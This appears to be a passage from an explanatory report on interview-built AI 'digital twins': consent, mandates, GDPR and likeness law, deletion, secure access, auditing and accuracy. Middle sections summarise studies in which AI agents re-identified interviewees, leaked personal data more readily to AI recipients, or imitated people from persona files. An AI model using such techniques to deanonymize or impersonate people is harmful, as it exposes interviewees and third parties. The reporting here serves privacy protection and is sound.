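Under specific consent, a donor agrees to one study with a stated purpose. Under broad consent, the donor agrees to a range of future studies and relies on a committee to screen them. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 under broad consent for health-related research. Participants who withdraw can choose whether to stop further contact, further access to their health records, or all further use of their data and samples. Under renewable consent, which the biobank literature usually calls dynamic consent, donors receive news of proposed studies, often through a website, and can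 change their choices over time.

A dispute in Arizona shows how broad consent can fail. From 1990, members of the Havasupai Tribe gave blood samples to researchers at Arizona State University. The consent form mentioned behavioral and medical disorders in general terms, but many donors understood that the purpose was to study diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid $700,000 to settle the case and returned the samples. A developer that relied on consent to "research to improve our products" would be taking a similar risk, because people could agree to that wording with narrower uses in mind.

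Broad consent can work for forecasts if an independent committee reviews new uses and the company publishes only totals. It is a weak basis for counting a twin's answers in a decision, because a mandate for "any question about AI" would cover questions the bus driver could not have imagined when she signed. She would have no reason to think her interview contained the answers to them.

Specific consent has the opposite problem. If the company has to contact the bus driver every time it wants to ask her twin something, it could put the question to her directly. Renewable consent avoids both problems, though it has drawbacks. She authorizes her twin to answer on a defined subject for a limited time, the company tells her about each new question, and she can exclude any she doesn't like. Many people will ignore these messages, so the company should treat silence as agreement only for subjects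 they have already authorized.

Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues (2026) also favor such limits. In *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, a consensus paper by 23 authors, they say developers should treat simulations of real people as tools for particular contexts rather than as general-purpose technology.

### The permissibility principle for digital duplicates

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a general test in 2024. They use the term "digital duplicate" for a partial and at least semi-autonomous digital recreation of a real person, which would include an interview-built twin. They call their test the minimally viable permissibility principle, after the "minimum viable product" of software companies, because they wanted a principle that most people could accept whatever their moral theory. Kozlovski and Makhortykh (2025), in *Digital Dybbuks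 and Virtual Golems*, who apply it to the testimonies of Holocaust survivors, divide it into five conditions:

- The person gives informed consent to the creation and continuing use of the duplicate.
- The duplicate has at least some minimal positive value.
- People who deal with the duplicate know that it is one.
- Someone takes appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
- There is no reason to think that the situation requires the real person's presence.

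Danaher and Nyholm claim only that meeting all five conditions is enough to make a duplicate permissible, so one that fails a condition may still be defensible.

They set a high standard for consent. The person must know who is copying them and why. They should be able to try the twin before anyone else uses it, and to veto it. The person can also withdraw later, and the developer must ask again before changing the twin's form or use. The company in the reporting case falls well short, since the bus driver has never seen her twin and may not know that it exists.

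The condition about presence is harder to apply. Danaher and Nyholm give the example of a busy man who creates a duplicate to chat with his spouse every evening. The duplicate might be good company, but the point of the conversation was for him to listen himself. People who value voting as something a citizen does in person will see a vote on AI values the same way, while those who accept proxies will disagree. Danaher and Nyholm expect views about presence to vary between cultures and change over time. Their principle can rule out the company's tally for lack of consent, but it cannot show that a twin may vote for someone who has consented, because it does not resolve this dispute about presence.

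Permission to create a twin also does not settle whether its words count as the person's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed to let researchers build a model of him from his writings, and they tested whether experts could tell its answers from his. His consent made the experiment permissible but did not commit him to anything the model wrote.

Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise several doubts about the consent condition, including whether a person can withdraw consent. They also ask whether a duplicate might be something nobody can consent to, just as nobody can consent to being a slave. The comparison seems too strong for a twin that only answers survey questions and can be deleted at its source person's request. It would better fit a contract that gave a company permanent, irrevocable use of someone's twin.

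Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, object that the principle does not settle who controls the data or how to enforce the conditions. They argue that people should own their twins, with the right to exclude others, authorize uses and share in the profits. Jurcys co-founded a personal data company, so he has a commercial interest in this proposal. Bonagiri and colleagues think neither the person nor the provider should be treated as the twin's owner, and would instead give people enforceable rights to inspect, correct, restrict and retire the model.

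Rights of this kind fit a mandate better than ownership does. If the bus driver owned her twin, she could sell it, and the buyer could then use it in decisions she knew nothing about. Ownership would also give her little control over the twin's answers, which depend on a language model that somebody else owns.

### A mandate for the reporting case

If the company wants to count the twins' answers on its reporting rule, it needs a new document from each interviewee. The document should be short enough that people will read it before signing. It might contain these terms:

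- Subjects: My twin may answer questions about when the company's AI assistant may report a user or contact anyone outside a conversation. It may not answer questions about my family, my health or how I vote in elections.
- Decisions: The company may count each answer as one voice in an advisory tally, which its policy staff must consider before they set a rule. My twin may not accept any terms or give any consent for me as a user.
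- Checking: The company will show me each question and my twin's answer before it counts the answer. I can correct the answer, withhold it or reply myself.
- Model changes: My twin runs on the model version named here. Before the company changes the model, the instructions or the data, it will show me how the old and new twins answer the same ten questions. This mandate pauses until I accept the change.
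- Payment: The company pays me $30 for reading and considering this form, whether or not I sign it. It pays nothing for individual answers.
- End date: This mandate ends in twelve months unless I renew it. I can end it sooner, at any time and without giving a reason.
- Death: This mandate ends if I die or can no longer make my own decisions, and the company will then delete my twin. I can choose here to let it continue until the end date instead. Nobody else can extend it.
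- Responsibility: The person named here answers for mistakes and must reply to my complaints within two weeks.

The subject clause covers the next few questions of this kind, such as whether the assistant may call an ambulance for a user. It would not cover whether the assistant should discuss religion, even though that is also a question about AI values. A person who has thought about reporting when she signs has some idea of what she is delegating.

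The decision clause describes the tally as advisory because the company will probably keep the final say. If so, the company should tell people this before they sign. Someone who believes she is helping to set a rule, when she is only offering an opinion, has given her mandate under a misunderstanding.

Payment could distort who signs. If the company paid only those who agreed, interviewees who needed the money would have a reason to sign without reading. If it paid nobody, it would mostly hear from people with time to spare. Paying all interviewees for their time, whether or not they sign, would reduce both problems. Organizers of citizens' assemblies often pay members on the same principle.

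Refusals are a bigger problem. Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 interviewees sign. People who distrust the company are probably less likely to sign, and they may well be more likely to support the strict rule. The company cannot count the other 600 people's twins, because those people have refused or have not replied. It can only report a tally of 400 and state how many people declined.

The death clause follows the law on powers of attorney, which normally end when the person who gave them dies. After an interviewee dies, nobody can correct the twin with the authority the interviewee had. Kozlovski and Makhortykh raise the possibility of relatives using a dead person's duplicate to promote a political cause that the person opposed. The option to continue until the end date is for interviewees who would prefer to have a say in a decision already under way.

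### Simulated opinions under European data protection law

Most lawmakers who have dealt with digital copies of people had faces and voices in mind. A twin that is built from interviews and picks one of three written options has neither. Data protection law is more useful here, because it covers information about people in any form.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data, because an opinion about a person is information relating to that person. By the same reasoning, a record that interviewee 417's twin chose the strict rule is personal data about interviewee 417, even if the prediction is wrong. The record remains personal data when a number replaces her name, as long as someone can still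 link the number to her.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data revealing political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. An organization may process such data only on certain grounds, and the most obvious one for a company is explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this protection also covers data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. A transcript in which a person discusses political parties is clearly covered. A twin's predicted answer about reporting people to the police probably is too, though a company might argue that a view about a software rule is not a political opinion.

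Under Article 5, organizations must collect data for specified purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. The regulation is more lenient towards scientific research, but a company that sets rules for its product by counting simulated votes would have trouble arguing that this is scientific research.

Interviewees in the EU would also have several individual rights:

- Access (Article 15): An interviewee can ask for a copy of her data, which should include the transcript and any stored answers linked to her.
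- Withdrawal of consent (Article 7): Withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. It does not make the company's earlier processing unlawful.
- Erasure (Article 17): After she withdraws, the company must delete her data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. There is an exception for research that deletion would seriously impair.
- Objection (Article 21): If the company relies on its own legitimate interests instead of her consent, she can object, and it must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue.
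- Automated decisions (Article 22): She has a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on her.

The right concerning automated decisions is of limited help here, because a general reporting rule is not a decision about the bus driver in particular, and the company's staff would set the rule after seeing the tally. Article 22 would matter more if the company treated a twin's answer as a user's consent and the assistant then reported that user without human involvement. Bonagiri and colleagues argue more broadly that rules about decisions take effect too late, because a therapist or manager may already trust a model's claims about what a person thinks before anyone makes a formal decision.

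They also point out that consenting to data processing is different from consenting to being modeled. A person can correct a wrong address, but it is less clear how to correct an inference spread across a model's internal state. They propose extending the GDPR's rights so that people could find out when someone is simulating them, contest the model's outputs and restrict where it is used. At present, an interviewee can use her rights over the data to stop the twin, but those rights do not settle whether the twin speaks for her. Even explicit consent that satisfied Article 9 would not amount to a mandate unless it also authorized the twin to represent her.

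The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, though member states may pass their own rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the regulation, including to parts that affect AI, so a company should check the text in force before relying on any of these articles.

### Laws on likeness and digital replicas

Denmark plans to give people rights over digital imitations of themselves. The government and six opposition parties agreed on the plan in June 2025. Their agreement, published by the Danish Ministry of Culture, covers realistic imitations of personal characteristics such as appearance and voice. Mondaq's *A New Sense Of Self* reported that the government first planned to bring the law into force on 31 March 2026. Later drafts moved the date to July, and then a general election interrupted the process. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning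 Your Own Face Need a Law?*, Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced the bill, L 49, on 8 October 2026, with a first reading on 22 October. It is not yet law, and the government wants it to take effect in January 2027.

The bill would generally prohibit people from publishing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance, voice or movements without that person's consent. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. Whoever published the imitation would have to show that they had consent, and the person could later withdraw it for future publication, although a contract might affect how they can do so. The bill exempts satire and social criticism. A briefing by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains that the law would also give people grounds to have imitations removed from online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

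The bill does not appear to cover simulated opinions. The earlier draft refers to a person's "physical characteristics", and Biometric Update's *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses* quotes Stampe describing the new bill as "securing the right to one's own body and voice". The bus driver could object under this law if the company published a video in which a realistic copy of her explained her support for the strict rule. She could not object to a spreadsheet row that recorded the same answer, because it does not imitate her body or voice and because the company has not published it.

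If this approach were extended to opinions, someone who sold the rights to her simulated opinions might find it hard to get them back. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) points out that Denmark would turn a personality right into a form of intellectual property, which people might be able to transfer and exploit commercially.

In the United States, the NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a federal right over digital replicas. It defines a replica as a highly realistic, computer-generated representation that people can readily identify as an individual's voice or visual likeness, so it would not cover a text-only twin. Its licensing rules are still a useful model for mandates. An adult's license could last no more than ten years and would have to be in writing, with the person's signature and a reasonably specific description of the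 intended uses. Congress has already passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but that law deals with intimate images, as Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes* explains.

Several states have passed replica laws. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. California and New York have restricted contracts that let an employer use a digital replica of someone's voice or likeness in place of work the person would have done. In both states, such a term can be unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. Illinois has added digital replicas to its law on publicity rights. None of these laws treats a predicted opinion as a replica, but a company that advertised a product with a real interviewee's name next to her twin's support for it could still violate laws that protect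 names against commercial use.

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of someone's preferences, psychological trends or attitudes. A twin's answers fit that description well. But the Act's right to deletion covers information that the business collected from the person, so an interviewee might have a weaker claim to deleting her twin's stored answers than to deleting her transcript.

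Sciencenews.dk's *Digital doppelgängers may extend lifespan* quotes Sebastian Porsdam Mann, a bioethicist at the University of Copenhagen, as saying that nothing legally stops people from making a personalized language model without consent. This is too strong for a company subject to the GDPR, because such a company needs a legal basis to process the person's data. It is closer to the truth for a private individual who builds a twin of an acquaintance for fun, since the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities, and for many companies in American states without a general privacy law.

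### Why deletion depends on how the twin works

A right to withdraw is only useful if the company can carry out the withdrawal. This is fairly simple with a prompted twin, because the interview is only in the prompt and not in the language model itself. If the company deletes the transcript, the twin no longer exists.

The company still has to find every copy. These may include the audio recording, the AI interviewer's notes from the conversation, backups, and the company's logs of prompts sent to the model. If another company runs the model, that company's logs may contain the transcript too. The twin's past answers are also data about the person, and the company should delete them or remove every link to her.

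Deleting the transcript does not undo a decision the company has already made. If the bus driver withdraws before the company sets its rule, the company should remove her answer from the tally, leaving 249 of 999 twins in favor of the strict rule. If she withdraws a year later, the rule can stand, just as an election result stands when a voter changes her mind, but the company should stop using her answer as evidence in new decisions.

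Fine-tuning makes withdrawal much harder. Each training example slightly adjusts many of the model's internal numbers, and later examples adjust the same numbers again, so nobody can isolate and remove what came from one interview. The model may also have memorized passages that it can reproduce. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Deleting the training file may therefore not end the company's obligations.

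The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without that person's data. Park and colleagues trained and tested five fine-tuned versions of an open-weight model, each leaving out a different fifth of the participants. Each participant's data therefore went into four versions, and removing one person completely would mean retraining all four. This is feasible with about a thousand participants, particularly because the researchers trained small add-on adapters and left the original model unchanged. Retraining would be far more expensive if a developer had mixed the interviews into the training data of its main assistant.

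Engineers have looked for ways to remove a person's data without retraining the whole model. One is to divide the training data into separate portions and train a component on each, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one component. Others try to make a finished model "unlearn" particular examples, but it is hard to verify that the information is gone. A company could also train a separate adapter for each person and delete it on request, though it would lose what a shared model learns by comparing people.

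Regulators can make a company delete models built with people's data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo app that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement required the company to delete models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, as well as the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

The developer in the reporting case should therefore keep the interviews out of all model training and promise this in the mandate. The twins would lose some accuracy. The fine-tuned Stanford model matched 75.2% of survey answers, compared with 72.8% for prompted twins that had both interviews and survey responses. A loss of 2.4 percentage points seems acceptable because it lets the developer make a withdrawal promise it can keep.

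### Twins built without consent

An organization may not need to interview someone to model them. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of a person's mind built without the person's knowledge or meaningful consent. The material might come from purchased data, workplace monitoring or activity on a platform. *Threshold of Personhood, Death, and Grieving* (Adewuyi, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Meta received a US patent on a system that simulates a person's presence on social media using data from their past interactions. Meta may not build the system, but the patent shows how much of the raw material platforms already hold.

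The developer in the reporting case could be tempted in the same way. Millions of people use its assistant, and their conversations probably reveal more about them than a two-hour interview would. The developer could build a twin of every user and announce a tally of millions of answers. But without the users' permission to build or query the twins, that tally would be a worse basis for a decision than the original 1,000 answers.

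Better accuracy does not excuse a shadow twin, and Bonagiri and colleagues argue that it can make the twin more dangerous. A model that can predict which arguments will persuade someone when she is tired could help a therapist avoid upsetting her, or help a company choose the best moment to sell her something. The reporting rule raises a similar risk. If the company can predict which users would object to being reported, it can also predict which objections the right message would overcome.

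A person's refusal also needs protection. If the bus driver withdraws and the company deletes her transcript, an employee could still ask a model to answer as a female bus driver in her city whose brother was arrested on a false report. Bonagiri and colleagues consider such stand-ins a concern when an organization treats them as showing what a specific person thinks. A promise to delete a twin should therefore include a promise not to rebuild it from other sources.

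Twins of public figures are a harder case. Anyone can read a politician's speeches, and the GDPR relaxes its ban on processing political opinions when people have clearly made those opinions public themselves. A researcher might reasonably use the speeches to predict how the politician would vote on a bill about AI. But she has not authorized anyone to count the prediction as her vote, and a company that published it without clearly labeling it as a prediction could mislead people about her position.

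### Other people in the interview

An interview transcript can also contain information about people other than the interviewee. The bus driver's story involves her brother and the neighbor she accused, and neither man agreed to be part of an AI model. The Stanford script makes such disclosures likely because it invites participants to talk about the arrests of family members and friends.

Biobanks face a related problem, since one person's DNA reveals something about their relatives. An interview can reveal more in some ways, because it contains specific accusations, and the twin may add to them. If someone asked the bus driver's twin why the neighbor lied, the model might make up a plausible motive. In the EU, the neighbor and the brother have their own data protection rights if they are identifiable, and Article 10 of the GDPR places special restrictions on data about criminal convictions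 and offenses.

The company can't simply ask everyone for consent. A letter asking the neighbor for permission would reveal what the bus driver had said about him. She would have good reason to be angry, and her brother might be angry too.

Removing every mention of other people would protect them but make the twin less accurate. The arrest of the bus driver's brother is the main reason to expect her to choose the strict rule, and without it her twin might choose differently. The company could remove only the identifying details, so that the transcript mentions a relative whom the police arrested after a false report but gives no name, place or date. It should also block questions about third parties and delete passages about them at their request. People who know the bus driver may still recognize her brother, so the company should warn her before the interview so that she can decide what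 to leave out.

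## Storing the interviews and restricting access to the twins

A developer that stores 1,000 life-story interviews has to protect the people who gave them. It also has to let someone outside the company check the twins' answers, because the company has an interest in the result. Most ways of making that check easier give other people access to more of the interviews.

### Why a life story stays identifiable without a name

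Replacing names with pseudonyms, as the Stanford researchers did, removes only the most obvious identifier. Ordinary facts can also identify a person when combined. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together uniquely identify about 87% of Americans. A two-hour interview contains far more detail. Many women drive buses, but few of them have a brother who was arrested on a neighbor's false report, and perhaps only one of those also grew up in a particular town and left school to look after her mother.

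In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews that its AI interviewer had held with professionals about their use of AI, after redacting some details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists. The scientists discussed published work in 24 of them, and Li used widely available AI tools to link six of the 24 to particular publications, for less than 50 cents per attempt. Some of the publications were dissertations, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee. In several cases the scientist could be identified only by combining details from different answers, which the AI interviewer's follow-up questions had drawn out. The Stanford interviewer also uses follow-up questions to draw out details.

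Being identified could harm these people, since some had criticized colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the public release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured members of the general workforce that nothing they shared would be personally attributed to them, which many people would take as a promise of anonymity.

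Later studies searched all 1,250 transcripts. Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) found 53 transcripts that pointed to one person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. The true numbers may be higher, because the dataset doesn't include a list of interviewees and the researchers could count only the matches they could verify.

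To get around this, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five strongest AI setups named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Masking names gave little protection. In a sample of transcripts that models had identified, at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% after masking. Replacing telling details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy, but it would also make a twin less accurate. If a bus driver's transcript describes her as a baker in another city, her twin may answer the reporting question differently.

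All the people in that test had web pages about them, so a stranger would probably have much less success with a bus driver who rarely posts online. But her neighbor could recognize the story of the false report in a minute, and he is probably the last person she would want to read it.

Someone has to keep a record of who gave which interview in order to show the bus driver her twin's answer, or to delete her transcript when she asks. Complete anonymity would therefore make a mandate unworkable. It is safer for one organization to hold the transcripts and another to hold the list of names, so that a thief would have to steal from both to match them.

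The company can also store less of each interview. A voice recording identifies a person, and a text-only twin does not need it, so the company can delete the audio once it has checked the transcript. It may not need the whole transcript either. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of the interview material, the twins' accuracy on the social survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Condensing each interview into bullet points gave 68.7%, but a summary keeps the facts that identify people, so random cutting protects them better. But a random cut would probably remove the one passage that matters for a particular question, such as the one about the arrest of the bus driver's brother.

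### Stanford's plan for sharing its twins

In 2024, Park and colleagues published a plan for giving other researchers access to their "agent bank", the collection of twins and the data behind them. The plan mainly set out what users may ask, whether they see individual answers or only totals, and who may use the system.

Academic researchers who signed a usage agreement would get open access to aggregate results on fixed tasks, which are the surveys and experiments the project had already run. For example, a political scientist could look up how the twins of women over 50 answered a question about trust in the courts. She could also suggest a new question, which the project would review before adding.

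Access to individual answers on open tasks would be harder to get. A researcher would have to explain the project's purpose and how it might harm participants. Once approved, she could use an API, a connection that lets her software send her own questions to the twins on Stanford's server and receive their answers. She would need this access to see how each twin chose among the three draft reporting rules.

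The transcripts would stay at Stanford in both cases, apart from a sample to show their format. Users would have to accept limits on commercial use, and participants could still withdraw. The project would keep an audit log of how people used the API, and could widen or narrow access in response. Park and colleagues warned that someone could identify a participant by asking a twin probing questions, without seeing the interview. Someone could also manipulate a twin into producing a harmful statement and then attribute it to the real person.

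In the November 2026 revision of the study, Park and colleagues say that they have not publicly released the interviews or the simulations built from them. The code, the study instruments and the totals are openly available. Academics can apply for participants' de-identified survey answers, the twins' answers to the same surveys and a table of demographic data. In their data availability statement, Park and colleagues do not mention letting researchers ask the twins new questions, which was the most useful and riskiest part of the original plan.

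The revision also discloses that Park and two of his co-authors, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, cofounded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behavior. A fourth author, Robb Willer, holds equity in Simile, and a fifth, Jonne Kamphorst, cofounded another simulation company, Prior Foundry. The researchers designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. They state that nobody has used or will use the interviews or the twins commercially. Stanford University holds all the data.

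This arrangement keeps the data away from the companies, but the researchers still bring them their experience. Simile can use what its founders learned at Stanford to build twins from interviews it collects itself without breaking any promise to the Stanford participants. Secretly using the old transcripts to improve a product would break one. The university's review board could investigate a complaint, but the 2024 plan left the project in control of the audit log. The reporting case has even less separation, because the developer holds the transcripts, runs the twins and sells the assistant. It could at least copy Stanford's division by handing the transcripts to a university or charity with no stake in the reporting rule.

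### Publishing the transcripts

If the company published all 1,000 transcripts and its prompt, anyone could rebuild the twins, repeat the query and compare the totals, as long as the same version of the model was still available. No other option allows such a thorough public check.

It also exposes everything permanently. If an interviewee later withdrew, she could stop the company from using her transcript, but not the people who had already copied it. She also can't consent for the other people in her story. The company should rule this option out for interviews about people's lives.

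### Secure research rooms

A secure research room is usually a computer system where approved researchers can work with data but cannot take it away. Staff or software check the results before researchers can export them. An auditor using such a system could read the interview transcripts, run the twins and compare their answers with the published tally. The public would see only the auditor's findings.

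UK Biobank's recent history shows the risk of letting sensitive data leave a controlled system. Arab48, a news site, reported that until late 2024 researchers could download the biobank's data to their own systems. Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne* describes a March 2026 Guardian investigation that found scientists had accidentally posted some of the data online when sharing their analysis code. One file contained the hospital diagnoses of more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's permission, the journalists found that person's record using only a month and year of birth and one major operation. UK Biobank sent about 80 takedown notices in the second half of 2025, but copies remained elsewhere. It said it knew of no case in which anyone had identified a participant from the data.

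A month later the British government disclosed that sellers had advertised the biobank's data on Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce platform, and that at least one listing appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. According to The Whistler's *UK Biobank Breach Exposes 500,000 Records On Alibaba*, the data came from three research institutions whose users had misused what they were allowed to download. Alibaba removed the listings, and IBTimes UK's *UK Biobank Data Leak* reports that the government believed nobody had bought the data. UK Biobank suspended access and began limiting the size of files that researchers could export. In November 2026 the Chinese news outlet Caixin reported that UK Biobank would reopen access in stages, with fuller vetting of researchers and their institutions and active monitoring for violations.

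Vetting alone had failed here, since the institutions were approved users. A limit on file size would also protect interviews less than it protects genetic data or medical scans. A Stanford transcript contains about 12,000 words, counting both speakers, so a thousand transcripts take up roughly 65 megabytes as plain text, about as much as a minute of phone video. A room for interviews would need a stricter rule that allows only totals and short written findings to leave, after a person has read them.

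The strongest language models run on their providers' servers, so each query to a twin would send a transcript out of the room. The custodian could run an open-weight model inside the room, but it would be somewhat less accurate. In the Stanford study, Qwen3.5-27B without fine-tuning matched 69.0% of survey answers when it had both interviews and survey responses, while Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8%. If the company used Claude for its tally and the auditor used Qwen, some of their answers would differ even if neither had done anything wrong. To repeat the company's query on Claude, the auditor would need a contract under which the provider keeps no copy of the prompts.

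### Access to answers only

Under query-only access, users send questions and receive answers but never see a transcript. This prevents them from copying whole interviews, but the twins' answers can still reveal parts of them. A user who could ask anything might ask the bus driver's twin whether the police had ever arrested a close relative, and the twin would probably answer yes.

*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler form of the problem in AI assistants that keep a hidden profile of their user. An outsider who sent only ordinary requests could infer parts of the profile from the assistant's choices, such as repeatedly picking vegetarian restaurants. Filtering the assistant's responses left much of this leakage in place, and stricter controls reduced it but made the assistant less useful. Twins should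 face the same trade-off because a twin is useful only if the interview shapes its answers. A twin reveals little if it can only choose among three reporting rules, but could reveal a great deal if it answers hundreds of questions for the same user.

Many of a twin's answers are also guesses, because the interview does not cover the question. Users often cannot tell these guesses from what the person really said. If pressed, the twin of a man who has never stolen anything might confess to a theft. That false confession could hurt him as much as a true one if someone published it under his name.

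The risk grows if twins talk to each other, as they would in a simulated debate about the reporting rule. *The Interlocutor Effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared how language models handle personal data depending on who they are told will receive it. Over 3,464 interactions, telling the model that the recipient was an AI agent raised leakage by up to 23 percentage points. The experiment did not involve twins built from interviews, but a company that ran such a debate should treat its record as carefully as the interviews.

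Even totals can reveal an individual's answer. Suppose the company reports that 250 of 1,000 twins chose the strict rule. The bus driver then withdraws, and the company corrects the figure to 249 of 999. Anyone who knows that she withdrew now knows how her twin answered. A user who can request totals for small groups could also learn her twin's answer by requesting the total for female bus drivers in her state. The usual remedies are to refuse totals for groups below a minimum size, to publish corrections in batches, and to add a small random error to each figure.

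Approved users could check the result by repeating the company's question and seeing whether they get similar totals, but they could not tell whether the twins came from real interviews or whether the company had quietly added a sentence about the dangers of false reports to the prompt.

### Twins that people hold themselves

The company could instead give each interviewee her own transcript and prompt, in a file on her phone or in an account she controls, and delete its copy. It would then send each question to her twin, and she could look at the answer before it went back. The company would learn only that answer, and a thief would have to break into 1,000 phones or accounts separately to steal all the transcripts.

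The file would be valuable to a thief, however. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines "persona skills", portable files that distill a person's conversations into instructions for any compatible AI agent. The researchers built these files from the conversations of 50 simulated users. The files retained personal attributes, personality and style of speech, and an agent using one could disclose the attributes and imitate the person. Removing sensitive material beforehand mostly hid surface habits of speech and left background and personality exposed. Because the users were simulated, the study cannot show how well such a file would fool a real person's friends. The results do suggest that someone who copied the bus driver's file could write convincing messages in her name, and she is likely to have weaker security than a university.

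Outsiders would also find it hard to check a tally from twins that people hold themselves. The bus driver might have edited her file to make her twin more hostile to the police, or lost her phone and never replied. Editing the file would ruin a forecast that is supposed to rest on her interview. But if the twin is her proxy, she is entitled to change its instructions, just as she could with a human representative.

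### Checking a decision without exposing the interviews

Elections keep votes secret but still open to public checks by separating the ballot from the voter, so observers can count ballots without knowing who marked them. This works because a ballot needs no justification, whereas a twin's answer is only as reliable as the interview it is based on. To check the reporting tally, an outsider would want to confirm that the interviewees exist and gave their permission, that the company used the model and prompt it described, and that it counted correctly. The first two checks involve confidential material.

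An independent auditor could make these checks in a secure room. The interviewees or a regulator should choose the auditor, since a firm that depends on the company for future work has a reason to be lenient. The auditor would contact some interviewees to confirm that they are real and then rerun their twins.

An auditor could rerun a fairly small sample of the twins. The danger-to-life rule beat the strict rule by 610 to 250. If the strict rule had really come first, at least 181 of the 1,000 recorded answers would have to be false, and a random sample of 25 twins would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one false answer. In practice the auditor would need a larger sample, because a model sometimes answers the same question differently on a second run. The auditor would first have to measure how often such mismatches normally occur.

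The company could make tampering harder by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of every transcript and of the prompt before it asks the question. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the text of a long interview from the code alone. The auditor could then confirm that the company had not edited the interviews after seeing an unwelcome result. The fingerprints would not show that the original transcripts were accurate, so the auditor also has to speak to interviewees.

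Interviewees can do part of the checking if each can see a log of her own twin's activity. The log would list every question, who asked it and why, the twin's answer, and whether the company counted that answer. Stanford planned its audit log for the people running the project, but in the reporting case a log open to the source person would be more useful. The bus driver knows better than any auditor whether an answer sounds like her, and a thousand people can each check their own entries without anyone reading someone else's interview.

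Such a log would not record queries to a stolen copy of the transcript. It is also a sensitive profile, so the company has to protect it as carefully as the interview. If the log proves to the bus driver how her twin answered, her employer or husband could demand to see it. The secret ballot exists to prevent this kind of pressure. The risk may be small for a rule about reporting crimes, unless she lives with someone the rule might expose. The company could let her view the log only in a private session and give her no document to show to others.

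Everyone else would see the totals of 610, 250 and 140. The company should also publish the three draft rules, the prompt, the model version, the number of people who refused or withdrew, the auditor's findings, and how often the twins get this kind of question wrong. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but that accounts only for chance in who took part. Twins can also misjudge their source persons, and the company can measure that error only by asking some of those people the same question.

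## Testing whether the twin answers as the person would

Park and colleagues tested the Stanford twins on the core questions of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that covers topics including religion, race, gender roles and public policy. They counted how often each twin picked the same option as its source person. They left out 27 questions that closely resembled something in the interview script, because a twin could have answered those by repeating what the person had told the interviewer.

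When the participants repeated the survey two weeks later, they chose the same option 79.5% of the time. This test-retest agreement gives a sense of how much of a twin's error might come from people's own inconsistency.

### The 85% figure

The project's best-known result is that the twins are "85% as accurate" as the participants themselves. It comes from the 2024 version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, in which the twins ran on GPT-4o. The twins matched 68.85% of the participants' answers, so they got about three in ten wrong. The participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when asked again, and the 85% figure is the first percentage divided by the second.

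The November 2026 revision includes a benchmark for judging the ratio. Guessing the most common answer to each question for every participant, without using the interviews, gives the right answer 59.3% of the time, which is about 75% of the test-retest agreement.

| Method | Answers matched | Ratio to test-retest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Label-based twins | 60.4% | 76% |
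| Interview-built twins | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twins with interviews and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A ratio of 87% is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because always guessing the most common answer scores 75%. Giving the twins interviews closed half of the gap between that score and the participants' own consistency, and adding survey answers closed two-thirds. The five demographic labels closed almost none of it. However, guessing the most common answer only works if someone already knows what it is. For a new question, such as the one about reporting crimes, the developer would have to survey people to find out.

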